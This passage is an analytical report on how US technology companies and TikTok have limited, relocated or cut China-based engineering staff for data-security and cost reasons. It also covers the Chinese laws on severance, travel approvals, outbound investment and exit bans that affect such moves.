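A global workforce also makes round-the-clock support easier, because it is daytime in Shanghai when it is night in Washington. Escorting reduces this advantage, since an American escort has to be on duty at the same time. Microsoft can also draw on engineers in India and Europe, some of whom already worked on the Pentagon's cloud.

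Three of Microsoft's competitors described their own practices to ProPublica. Amazon Web Services and Oracle said they used no China-based staff to support federal customers, and Google said its sensitive government systems relied on people who met US location, citizenship and clearance requirements. These are the companies' own statements, but they suggest that Microsoft used support staff in China to save money and grow quickly, not because it was technically necessary.

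### TikTok's gateway

ByteDance's engineers in China had built much of TikTok, and the company had to keep the app running while preventing those engineers from seeing American users' data. Under Project Texas, a programme that took shape in 2022, TikTok moved this data to servers run by the American company Oracle. A separate unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security, was to control the gateway through which anyone else could reach the data. Oracle would also inspect the source code for hidden functions that could send data out without permission.

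A gateway like this can block a request automatically, without relying on a low-paid escort to understand a script during a video call. It can also release a total, such as the number of people who watched a video, without releasing their names. However, it protects only the data that has to pass through it.

In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, which indicated that staff in China had repeatedly accessed US user data. TikTok announced the same day that it was sending all its US traffic to Oracle, but it still kept backups of the data, including private messages, in its own data centres in Virginia and Singapore.

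The best-documented abuse happened that year, while TikTok was still building the new system. ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees trying to trace leaks to the press had obtained the data of two journalists and a small number of people connected to them. The employees had compared IP addresses, which give a rough location, to see whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff suspected of talking to them. The company dismissed four people, two in China and two in the United States. A ban on access from China would have covered only the two in China, while a rule that internal investigators may not search users' data without outside approval would have covered all four.

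Staff also bypassed the gateway. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that managers sometimes told workers in the US unit to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside official channels. In a court filing that July, the Justice Department said that employees had sent US users' personal data over Lark, ByteDance's internal chat system, and that some of it had ended up on servers in China. An employee who pastes a user's details into a chat to explain a bug moves them outside the gateway, though the employee may not intend to leak anything. Logs pose the same risk if they record what users did and engineers elsewhere can read them.

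TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on these protections. It also needed exceptions, because public posts have to cross the boundary for Americans and people abroad to watch each other's videos. Each exception needs its own limits so that staff can't use it to move restricted data.

Congress found the programme insufficient and in 2024 passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US operations or face a ban. In January 2026 a new American-controlled joint venture took responsibility for US user data. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture stores the data in Oracle's cloud, moderates content and retrains the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance.

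The new owners have less reason than ByteDance's managers did to let data bypass the gateway, and the Justice Department's data-security rule separately limits what staff in China may receive. But TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still controls, kept the US advertising and online shopping businesses. Advertisers will want to know how many people bought something after seeing their videos, and the joint venture has to decide how much detail about those people it can share.

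## Relocation offers, job cuts and laboratory closures

Dividing or supervising the work reduces what a company's engineers in China can do. Some companies have gone further and moved the jobs abroad, with or without the people who held them. Microsoft has the longest public record of this. In 2024, its engineers who declined a transfer could keep their jobs in China, but by October 2025 some who declined were losing theirs.

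### How a company moves a team

Microsoft seems to have chosen which work to move rather than which individuals. In May 2024 it made most of its relocation offers to people in machine learning, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In June 2026 it cut jobs at Azure but not in its developer division. Choosing whole teams is quicker than judging each engineer, but there may not be a post abroad for everyone. Only some of the Azure staff losing their jobs in 2026 got a relocation offer, according to Feng.

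The offers come with short deadlines. In mid-May 2024 Microsoft gave its engineers until 7 June, about three weeks, to decide whether to move their families to another continent.

If an engineer accepts a relocation offer, the company applies for a work visa. The table lists common visa routes into four countries named in reports of Microsoft's offers, with the rules as of 2025.

| Destination | Common route | Main condition | Government charges |
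|---|---|---|---|
| United States | L-1 transfer within a company | A year with the company abroad in the past three, and a managerial job or specialised knowledge | A few thousand dollars |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream, or a transfer permit | For the Global Talent Stream, a qualifying skilled job | C$1,000 per job for the Global Talent Stream, plus permit fees |
| Australia | Skills in Demand visa | An approved employer and a year's relevant experience | For large employers, a levy of A$1,800 for each year of the visa, plus application fees |
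| Ireland | Critical Skills Employment Permit | An eligible job above a minimum salary | €1,000 for up to two years |

The L-1 has no annual quota. The H-1B visa is limited to 85,000 new places a year for most employers, and a lottery decides who may apply. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on most new H-1B petitions for people outside the United States, initially for a year. The payment made the H-1B a poor way to bring someone from Shanghai. On the petition form for either visa, the employer must state whether it needs an export licence to share controlled technology with the person, so it must settle the deemed-export question before the engineer arrives.

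These charges are small compared with the cost of moving a household and paying a North American salary. Some AI staff need Chinese approval to travel, which can be a bigger obstacle.

The team in China also has to hand over its work. A team taking over a cloud service needs the code and its documentation, and has to know which alarms matter and what went wrong last time. The Azure staff whose jobs Microsoft cut in June 2026 had about a month between the email and their last day.

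A longer handover gives the new team more time to learn, but it also leaves people who know they are losing their jobs with access to the company's files. IBM seems to have put protecting its files first when it closed its Chinese research and development units in August 2024. Chinese media reported that it cut many of the staff off from internal systems before announcing the closure. Cutting off access that early leaves little chance of an orderly handover.

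### Severance in China

Under Article 47 of China's Labour Contract Law, severance is one month's pay for each year of service, a sum that employers and staff call "N". For someone who earns more than three times the local average wage, the law caps the monthly figure at three times that average and counts at most 12 years of service. These caps probably apply to many senior engineers, although an employer can pay more than the law requires.

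A company can't lawfully dismiss someone just because it would prefer to have the work done in Canada. It can argue that a major change in circumstances has made the contract impossible to perform, but it must first try to agree on new terms with the employee. If that fails, it must give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. A company that wants to lay off at least 20 people, or 10% of its workforce, generally has to explain its plan to the union or all staff 30 days ahead and report it to the local labour authority. An employee who proves that a dismissal was unlawful can claim the job back or double severance ("2N").

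Employers can avoid most of this if each person signs an agreement to leave, so they offer extra pay to those who sign. The technology news site 快科技 reported the terms Microsoft offered Azure staff in June (*微软两年内在华裁员三轮*, 2026). Everyone would get N plus four months' pay. Those who signed by 11 June would get two more months as a bonus and one to cover the transition, for a maximum of N+7.

The value of signing depends on length of service. The table shows the totals in months of pay, assuming every month is worth the same.

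| Years of service | N | N+4 | N+7 | 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 24 |

An engineer with three years at the company would get more by signing than by winning a case for unlawful dismissal. An engineer with 12 years there would get more by winning, but would have to bring the case, wait for the result and risk losing.

A generous severance package is not evidence that an employer cut jobs for security reasons. Mercedes-Benz was also cutting staff in China in 2026, after its sales there fell 27% in the first quarter. Some of its research and development staff received N+9, while others whose contracts had expired received only N, according to 快科技's *奔驰在华裁员范围扩大至研发制造岗* (2026).

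### Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and its new branches

Microsoft's first known relocation plan became public in June 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Microsoft Research Asia was seeking visas to move leading AI researchers from Beijing to a new laboratory in Vancouver. People at the company said the plan could affect 20 to 40 staff, and described it as a response to political tension and a way to stop Chinese technology companies from hiring the researchers away. TechRepublic, citing the news site Firstpost, reported that some researchers moved to Vancouver that year.

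Accounts conflict on how close the Beijing laboratory came to closing. In January 2024, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that nobody had discussed or advocated closing it. In 2026, however, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had considered shutting it but decided to relocate some of the leading staff instead. Lee was speaking on the record, and an admission could have driven researchers away. Reuters's sources were anonymous but had less reason to protect the laboratory's recruiting.

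Microsoft Research Asia opened a laboratory in Tokyo in November 2024 and one in Singapore in July 2025. Both cities are much closer to Beijing than Vancouver is and are within an hour of Beijing time, so they may suit researchers who would refuse a move across the Pacific. Singapore has also attracted Chinese AI companies, such as the start-up Manus. But the new laboratories also hire people from outside Beijing, so their opening does not show how many people left the city.

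### The 2024 transfer offer

In May 2024 Microsoft offered relocation to far more people. Reports at the time, which go back to the Wall Street Journal, put the number at 700 to 800. In August 2026 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the offer went to 1,000 "top engineers" and that about a third accepted. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered transfers in 2024 but gave no details.

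Both counts may be right. The lower one dates from the programme's first week, while Reuters described the whole of 2024, so Microsoft may have made more offers later. A third of 1,000 is about 330 people. No source gives an acceptance rate for the smaller group, so the two reports together don't support an estimate that about 250 people moved.

Accounts also differ slightly on the destinations. Xataka On listed the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, while Reuters cited the United States and three other Western countries.

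One person told the South China Morning Post that engineers who declined to relocate could stay with their teams in China. Another said that Microsoft had stopped hiring in the country. Microsoft AI has since advertised for scientists in Suzhou, so the freeze either ended or did not cover every team. Still, an engineer who heard about the freeze in May 2024 could reasonably have doubted that a job in China would last.

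Reuters' two sources said that many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies instead of relocating or staying in their jobs. There, the sources said, they could do research at the highest level and remain close to family. The sources gave no numbers, and Reuters did not name the new employers.

Family is a bigger obstacle to relocation than Microsoft executives in Redmond may realize. Work visas generally let an engineer bring a spouse and children, but not parents. Because China's one-child policy lasted until 2015, many of these engineers have no siblings to look after their parents if they leave.

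Because the offer was voluntary, the acceptance rate measures how many people preferred a job abroad to their alternatives in China, including their existing job. The rate might well be higher if the alternative were dismissal. The departures are awkward for Microsoft from a security point of view, because any engineer who left for a Chinese competitor took their know-how there, probably sooner than if Microsoft had made no offer. Chinese law lets an employer bind people who know its secrets to a non-compete agreement for up to two years if it pays them during that time. It is not known whether Microsoft used such agreements.

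### The Azure cuts of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft cut jobs in China in July 2025 and again in October. On 10 October, some Shanghai staff, mostly on the Azure team, received an email titled "Important Business Update", according to Pandaily's *Reports* (2025). The severance package was N+4, about three months' pay less than in July and with no signing bonus, according to TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly lays off Shanghai Azure staff amid ongoing global restructuring* (2025). Microsoft offered some people a move to Australia and laid them off if they declined.

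The next known round came in the first week of June 2026, when Azure staff in Beijing and Shanghai were notified by email that their jobs would end on 6 July. Some could move to Canada. Two people told Feng and colleagues that the cuts would affect between 200 and 400 workers, roughly 2% to 4% of the about 9,000 people Microsoft employed in China in 2024.

The table compares the four occasions on which Microsoft is known to have offered transfers.

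| Date | Staff who received offers | Destination | If they declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Some leading AI researchers in Beijing | Vancouver | Not reported |
| 2024 | 700 to 800, or about 1,000 | United States and other Western countries | Could stay in their jobs |
| October 2025 | Some of the Azure staff in Shanghai | Australia | Lost their jobs |
| June 2026 | Some of the 200 to 400 Azure staff facing cuts | Canada | Severance |

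Microsoft told the South China Morning Post that it had shared an "optional internal transfer opportunity with eligible employees" as part of managing its global business. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* that this statement presents the cuts as routine without denying them. The "optional" transfer is also a very different choice from the one in 2024, when an engineer could do nothing and keep the job.

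Several employees also cited tightening data rules in the US and China. Microsoft's choice of teams supports this explanation. Cloud engineers who repair a live service may come across customers' records, and a US Justice Department rule limits how much of that data people in China can see. People who write developer tools need such access less often, and Microsoft spared that division. Some of the rule's requirements, including audits, did not take effect until 6 October 2025, four days before the emails in Shanghai, although no report connects the two.

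Microsoft's overall workforce was also shrinking. It had about 223,000 full-time employees at the end of June 2026, down from 228,000, its first decline in a decade, according to 北京商报's *微软员工总数十年来首次下降* (2026). On 6 July, the day the Azure jobs in China ended, it announced 4,800 more cuts worldwide. In October an anonymous post claimed that Microsoft had laid off all its engineers in Vietnam. According to VietNamNet's *Microsoft lên tiếng về thông tin sa thải nhân sự*, the company said some of its changes affected jobs, but it gave no figures for Vietnam. Vietnam is not a country of concern under the data rule, so Microsoft evidently has other reasons to cut staff in Asia.

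Microsoft probably cut jobs in 2026 partly to save money, and it probably chose Azure jobs in China partly because of the data rules. Cost alone does not explain why a company would offer to move an engineer from Shanghai to Canada, where the same engineer will usually cost more.

### The closed offices

Microsoft's closure of at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years is weaker evidence of a security motive. Five company sources described to Reuters a strategy of retreat, but much of the retreat is related to sales. China has encouraged the use of domestic software since 2017. Reuters reviewed six government guides to buying computer systems, published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed a special government edition of Windows 10 but attached extra requirements.

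An office that sold Windows to provincial governments would have had less and less work, regardless of who had access to the Windows source code. Reuters does not report what each closed office did, so some may have employed engineers. Microsoft also ended sales through its authorised physical shops on the mainland in 2024, which was unrelated to access to technology.

### Amazon, IBM and Nokia

Amazon's cloud unit set up an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2018. The laboratory worked on graph neural networks, which learn from data about how things are connected, and contributed to the open-source Deep Graph Library. On 22 July 2025 Wang Minjie, one of its scientists, wrote on the messaging service WeChat that Amazon was dissolving the team because of "strategic adjustments amid US-China tensions", according to Verdict. A source with direct knowledge confirmed the closure to AFP (*Amazon shuts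 down Shanghai AI lab*, 2025).

Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser gave a different explanation, saying that the company had made a "difficult business decision" to eliminate some roles in the cloud unit, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon closes Shanghai AI research lab in latest cost-cutting move*. Digital Watch's *Amazon closes AI research lab in Shanghai as global focus shifts* described a global review to streamline operations. Amazon told the Chinese outlet Caixin that it was cutting jobs but did not directly confirm that it was closing the laboratory, according to TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025).

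The timing fits Amazon's account. The company had confirmed layoffs in its cloud unit's American teams on 17 July, five days before Wang's post, according to Caixin Global's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI lab amid strategic shift* (2025). The laboratory was also small and had published more than 100 papers, so there was probably less to steal there than in a team with access to live cloud systems. But Wang led the team and may have heard a reason that Amazon did not want to give in public. Politics could also have made the laboratory easy to cut when the company needed savings.

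Falling sales are a plausible explanation for IBM's job cuts in China, where its revenue fell by almost a fifth in 2023. Caixin Global counted more than 1,700 research staff who lost their jobs in August 2024, while early press reports put the number at more than 1,000. IBM said that it adjusts its operations as needed and would still be able to support clients in the region, and it told staff that the work would move to other countries. A company worried about secrets would also move the work, so the move alone does not show the motive.

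The largest recent case is Nokia, which makes telecommunications equipment and is not mainly an AI company. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would close a research and development centre in Hangzhou with about 1,600 staff. The centre develops radio technology and will shut by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *China-Rückzug bei Nokia*. 凤凰网's *裁员1600人！诺基亚关闭中国研发中心* (2026) says that centres in Beijing, Chengdu, Qingdao and Shanghai will close too, but TechNode's *Nokia reportedly plans Hangzhou R&D center closure, affecting 1,600 jobs* (2026) describes only possible changes under discussion.

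Nokia said that its Chinese business had declined for years and that it was adjusting its operations to match. Its sales in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, fell from almost €2.2 billion in 2018 to €913 million in 2025. Its workforce there fell from about 13,700 in 2020 to 7,200 in 2025, a drop of 47%, compared with about 15% across the company.

*前诺基亚人深度复盘* (老解, 2026), a former employee's account, attributes the shrinking of Nokia's centre in China to economics. Nokia originally came to China to hire capable, low-wage graduates to work on global products. Wages then rose, and the best graduates began to choose Huawei or internet companies. Nokia gave new projects to India, where pay is lower, and to eastern Europe, which is also closer to head office's time zone. The centre in China got fewer new projects and shrank further. The Hangzhou staff were to receive N+3 severance,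 which is one month's pay for each year of service plus three months' pay.

China's security concerns played a part at Nokia. Nokia executives said in September 2025 that they had received notice that China would exclude the company from its market on national security grounds, 凤凰网 reports. The Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat saw Nokia's 2025 buyout of its Chinese joint-venture partner as preparation for leaving, according to 聯合新聞網's *避陸地緣風險…諾基亞關閉杭州廠 重押美國AI、雲端服務大餅*. Losing the big Chinese network operators as customers also made leaving easier, because Nokia no longer had to worry about offending them.

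| Case | Company's stated reason | Other account | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, June 2026 | Managing a global business | Employees: tighter data rules in both countries | Data rules, with general cuts |
| Amazon laboratory, July 2025 | Business decision to eliminate roles | Laboratory scientist: US-China tensions | Unclear; general cuts were under way |
| IBM research and development, August 2024 | Adjusting operations as needed | Falling revenue in China | Probably falling sales |
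| Nokia Hangzhou, August 2026 | Declining business in China | Former employee: wages and lost market share | Falling sales and cost |

Where a company moves work is often a better clue to its motives than what it says. Nokia moved work to cheaper countries, which is consistent with trying to save money. Microsoft offered engineers jobs in Canada, Australia and Ireland, where it would save little or nothing on pay. Other companies' motives are harder to infer. Citigroup announced in June 2025 that it was cutting about 3,500 technology jobs in Shanghai and Dalian and would spread the roles across its other global centres, which could serve to cut costs or address security concerns.

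### Microsoft's case for staying

The executives who wanted Microsoft to remain in China had two main arguments, customers and talent, and they support keeping different people there.

Microsoft's sales of cloud and AI services to companies such as ByteDance have grown even as its sales to the Chinese state have disappointed. Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's operations in China until 2021, told Reuters that staff turnover fell partly because work for customers like ByteDance gave people something new to do.

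But sales to these customers are still small by Microsoft's standards. Analysts told Reuters that the AI part of the business may not last, because it relies on outside suppliers such as OpenAI. Chinese models such as Kimi are much cheaper and increasingly good, and customers do not need Azure to use them. Serving these companies also depends more on salespeople and support engineers than on a research laboratory. Amazon closed its Shanghai laboratory, yet its cloud business in China mainly serves multinationals and Chinese technology companies that operate abroad.

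Crozier also pointed to Microsoft's close relationship with the Chinese government, which goes back to the early 1990s. He said some days were harder because of geopolitics, "but we never had a crisis". The relationship probably makes it easier for Microsoft to operate in China, though it did not lead officials to buy much of the special government edition of Windows.

The argument about talent is stronger for the laboratory and the engineering teams. It weakens each time Microsoft narrows what their staff may work on, since an excellent engineer with restricted access is less useful to the company and has more reason to leave. The 2024 offer gave Microsoft a rough idea of what it would lose by leaving China altogether. About two-thirds of the engineers it most wanted to move declined to relocate. Some might have accepted if the alternative had been losing their jobs, but many already had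 other options in China.

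## China's own controls on the movement of AI staff and technology

As far as is publicly known, the engineers who turned down Microsoft's transfer offers in 2024 were free to accept them. Since then, the Chinese government has begun to restrict foreign travel by some leading AI specialists. Chinese officials fear that these specialists will take Chinese know-how to the United States, much as US officials fear that engineers in China will pass American companies' secrets to Chinese rivals. An employer that wants to move work out of China may therefore be unable to relocate some of the people who do it.

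### Permission to travel

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, though they had not banned such trips. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

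The restrictions had tightened by May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that China was limiting foreign travel by top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's approval to go abroad, even for a short trip (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Officials had already told several people to get approval for their families' travel and planned to add more people over time. It was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone under the earlier limits.

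China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and by their families. In 2026 it extended similar limits to private companies, where much of the country's best AI talent works.

All of this reporting relies on unnamed sources. The articles cite no published list or procedure, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Engineers can't look up whether the requirement applies to them, and presumably learn of it from an official or their employer. The reports are still fairly credible because they describe notices that people had already received and are consistent with how China treats state employees.

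It is less clear whether the approval system covers employees of foreign companies. The companies Bloomberg named are Chinese, and no report identifies an employee of Microsoft, Nvidia or AMD who needs approval. Officials could easily add one, since a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory may know as much as one at DeepSeek. But much of what the Microsoft researcher knows already belongs to an American company, so the Chinese government would gain less by keeping that researcher in China, unless it hoped the researcher would join a Chinese employer.

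### The Manus case

Bloomberg's sources said Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, made officials more afraid of losing technology and talent. The sources did not directly tie the travel limits to Manus.

Red Xiao founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports with little human help. That summer it rebranded itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China.

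Chinese press reports at the time said that the company, itself Chinese, had about 120 employees in the country. It moved just over 40 core technical staff, the people Beijing would most want to keep, to Singapore. It dismissed most of the others, offering severance of N+3 or 2N months' pay, where N is the number of years worked. It also stopped offering its service in China.

Moving gave Manus access to American money and technology. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* reports that it raised funds from US venture capitalists and used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. By then most of the staff worked in Singapore, and Manus said it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launch.

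In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security organisation, relays a report that Chinese authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country in March. If the report is right, moving the company had not put him beyond the authorities' reach, because he was back in China when they acted.

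On 27 April China's economic planning agency announced that its foreign investment security review office had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to reverse it. The order came four months after the sale closed, and Meta had already begun integrating the business. The agency gave no detailed reasons, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* (2026), so nobody outside the government can say how much the founders' citizenship, the work done in Beijing and Wuhan, or the transfer of the core team mattered to the decision.

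Meta then restricted Manus's access much as American companies restrict that of teams in China. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). It also told its own employees to stop using Manus for company projects. Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

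In August Manus told some users to save their data by the 23rd, because it would delete whatever they had generated since the day of the sale. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026) reports that the company began operating independently again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge. Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, was in talks to become its largest shareholder. It is unclear whether the authorities have lifted the reported travel ban on the chief executive.

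The order could reverse the sale and separate the computer systems, but engineers at both companies would still know what they had learned in five months of working together. That may be why China's next steps dealt with people before they left.

### Technology that needs a Chinese export licence

Since the early 2000s China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or allows only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added several techniques that matter to AI companies, including speech synthesis, speech recognition used in AI interfaces, and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The United States was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, which relies on such recommendations to choose what each user sees, and many observers saw the additions as a way to give Beijing a veto over the sale.

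To export a restricted technology, a company must get preliminary approval from the commerce authorities before serious negotiations and a licence after it signs a contract. The rules cover transfers out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, regardless of who owns the exporter. In principle they could apply to a speech-synthesis method that an American company's staff develop in Beijing and send to colleagues in Redmond.

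China's Export Control Law of 2020 also has a counterpart to the American deemed export rule. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual, apparently even if the item stays in China. The law has its own control lists, so it can cover items that are not in the technology catalogue.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its own advanced chip designs, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). If the final rule covers layouts that engineers in Shanghai produce for foreign employers, Nvidia or AMD could need an American licence to send the circuit data to China and a Chinese licence to send the finished layout back. But the rule may well cover only designs that Chinese companies own.

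### Decree 837: carrying technology abroad in people's heads

The State Council, China's cabinet, published Decree 837 on outbound investment on 1 June 2026, five weeks after the Manus order. It took effect on 1 July. News reports, including Stan's, say that it restricts transfers of technical staff, but the decree's text is narrower.

Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* reproduces the main articles. Under Article 13, people and companies investing abroad may not transfer technology whose export China prohibits, and they need a licence to transfer technology whose export it restricts. The article applies this to four ways of using people:

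- posting technical staff abroad
- organising people to work in another country
- giving technical guidance across borders
- arranging training across borders

Sending an engineer to Singapore is therefore lawful under Article 13 if no controlled technology goes with them. That condition is hard to check because, although a company can show that it copied no files, it would struggle to show that a speech specialist will not use what they learned at the old office in the new one.

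Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) connects the decree to "offshore washing", in which a Chinese technology company moves staff and assets abroad to raise foreign capital or prepare for a foreign sale. It says that Chinese regulators may now review a deal that takes place entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered. Freshfields' *PRC's first overarching outbound investment regulation* describes regulators tracing where a technology originated and how it moved offshore, both of which mattered in the Manus case.

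The decree covers enterprises, other organisations and resident individuals in China. Tracking People's Daily assumes that this includes foreign-owned subsidiaries but notes that officials have not said so. Even if it does, Article 13 may not cover an ordinary transfer inside an American company, because the article applies to "outbound investment", which means acquiring ownership, control or similar rights in a business or assets abroad. A founder who sets up a Singapore company and moves a team there is making such an investment, but Microsoft's Shanghai subsidiary acquires no such rights when one of its engineers takes a job at an existing office in Vancouver. The technology catalogue could still apply to what the engineer knows.

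For a large company, the fines are small, and the power to order the sale of shares and assets is a much greater threat. An investor who makes a prohibited investment and refuses to undo it pays between 0.5% and 1% of the amount invested. (The English version in Tracking People's Daily gives 5% to 10%, but the Chinese text beside it uses the per-thousand sign.) On a deal the size of Meta's, the maximum fine would be about $20 million.

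### Decree 841: stopping people at the border

Decree 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, is a general regulation on entering and leaving China, and much of it concerns visa fraud, travel warnings and agents who handle paperwork. The sentence that matters most to engineers is in Article 4. It allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control or technology exports in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The text appears in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

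The sentence applies regardless of employer, so it covers Chinese citizens at Nvidia's Shanghai office as well as those at Alibaba. It does not cover foreigners, such as an American in Suzhou, but CISTEC points out that China's 2013 law on entry and exit already lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case, and an export-control offence could lead to one.

Article 4 limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Article 6 requires the authorities to tell the person in writing why they are banned and how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases could easily fall within that exception, so an engineer might discover the ban only at the airport. When The National Law Review published *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, the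 government had issued no detailed rules for applying the provision.

宋 and 管 (2026) state in *841 号令深度解读*, a law-firm analysis, that Decree 841 adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving China. The approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore have another basis. An engineer who has broken no export rule faces little risk under the wording of the decree but could still be on the unpublished list.

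CISTEC thinks Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, even if the person has broken no specific export rule. But the translated sentence on technology requires a violation. The 2013 law already gave central government departments a broader power to stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security. Decree 841 seems mainly to have made the use of exit bans in technology cases explicit, rather than to have created the power.

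### Decree 835: penalties for obeying foreign rules

Decree 835, in force since 7 April 2026, deals with foreign laws that Beijing considers to reach improperly into China's affairs. Under Article 6, the justice authorities decide whether a foreign measure is improper and may announce their finding. They consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations. No organisation or individual may carry out or help carry out an improper measure, according to Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

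Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to comply with the foreign measure anyway. An American company's Shanghai subsidiary should qualify as a Chinese organisation, but its parent would not.

The government can put foreign companies and individuals who promote or take part in such measures on a "malicious entity list". *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (郑, 应, 梁 and colleagues, 2026) lists the consequences, which include expulsion, loss of the right to work or live in China, frozen assets, and a ban on sending data from China to the listed party. The data ban alone could stop an American company's engineers in Shanghai from working with headquarters. Under Decree 841, border officials also enforce any entry ban that comes with a listing.

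### The employer's bind

Suppose a Chinese citizen in Shanghai works on the layout of a data-centre chip for an American company, and new US rules require a licence the company does not have. Every option open to the employer carries some legal risk.

| What the employer does | Risk under US law | Risk under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the engineer's access unchanged | Illegal export | Little from these decrees |
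| Cuts off access but keeps the engineer | Little | Penalties under Decree 835, if China treats the US rule as improper |
| Transfers the engineer to Canada | The engineer's citizenship may still make a licence necessary | An exit ban, or a claim that the transfer exports controlled technology |
| Dismisses the engineer | Little | A labour claim, and possibly Decree 835 if the employer cites the US rule |

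Leaving access unchanged poses the most certain risk, because the US rule already exists and carries heavy penalties, while the Chinese risks depend on decisions officials have not yet made. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* nevertheless warns that complying with foreign law may create risk under Chinese law. Conventus Law says that any business that cuts normal commercial ties with Chinese counterparties to comply with foreign export controls is potentially exposed.

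Both firms are mainly concerned with customers and suppliers. An employee is a less obvious case, and the decree's test gives the employer a decent argument. The United States has a close connection to an American company's decision about who may read a chip design that the company made in California, closer than when it tells a data centre in Malaysia not to serve a Chinese customer. But the Chinese authorities decide how to weigh that connection against harm to China's interests.

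China has used the decree sparingly. In May and August 2026 its justice ministry invoked it to bar people from helping European Union investigations of the security-equipment company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. China's first blocking order, also in May, told people not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, but the commerce ministry issued it under older rules, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. None of these cases involved China penalising a foreign company for restricting its own staff.

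China also has a practical reason to hold back, since punishing Nvidia for withholding source code from engineers in Shanghai would give the company one more reason to move their jobs out of China. Exit bans are easier to use because they apply to individual Chinese citizens and can keep an engineer in China even if the employer leaves.

The conflict may affect how companies publicly explain cutting off Chinese staff. A company that says it did so to comply with US law supplies evidence for a case under Decree 835, which it can avoid by citing global business needs. Microsoft cited such needs for its Azure cuts in June 2026, two months after the decree took effect. It would probably have chosen bland wording anyway, but the decree is another reason not to treat such statements as complete.

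### The American warning and China's reply

On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the US Trade Representative issued a joint advisory about six Chinese decrees: Decrees 835, 837 and 841, and three others on supply chains, critical minerals and the protection of chip designs. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies told every American company with an interest in the Chinese market that it had reason to worry. The agencies warned that the decrees expose executives, staff and their families to prosecution, lawsuits, asset seizures and travel bans.

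Decree 842, on chip designs, concerns intellectual property more than staff. It gives Chinese companies new ways to challenge the protection of foreign semiconductor designs, and it lets the state license a protected design without the owner's consent in a national emergency. These provisions are unlikely to reassure a company that already hesitates to send designs to Shanghai.

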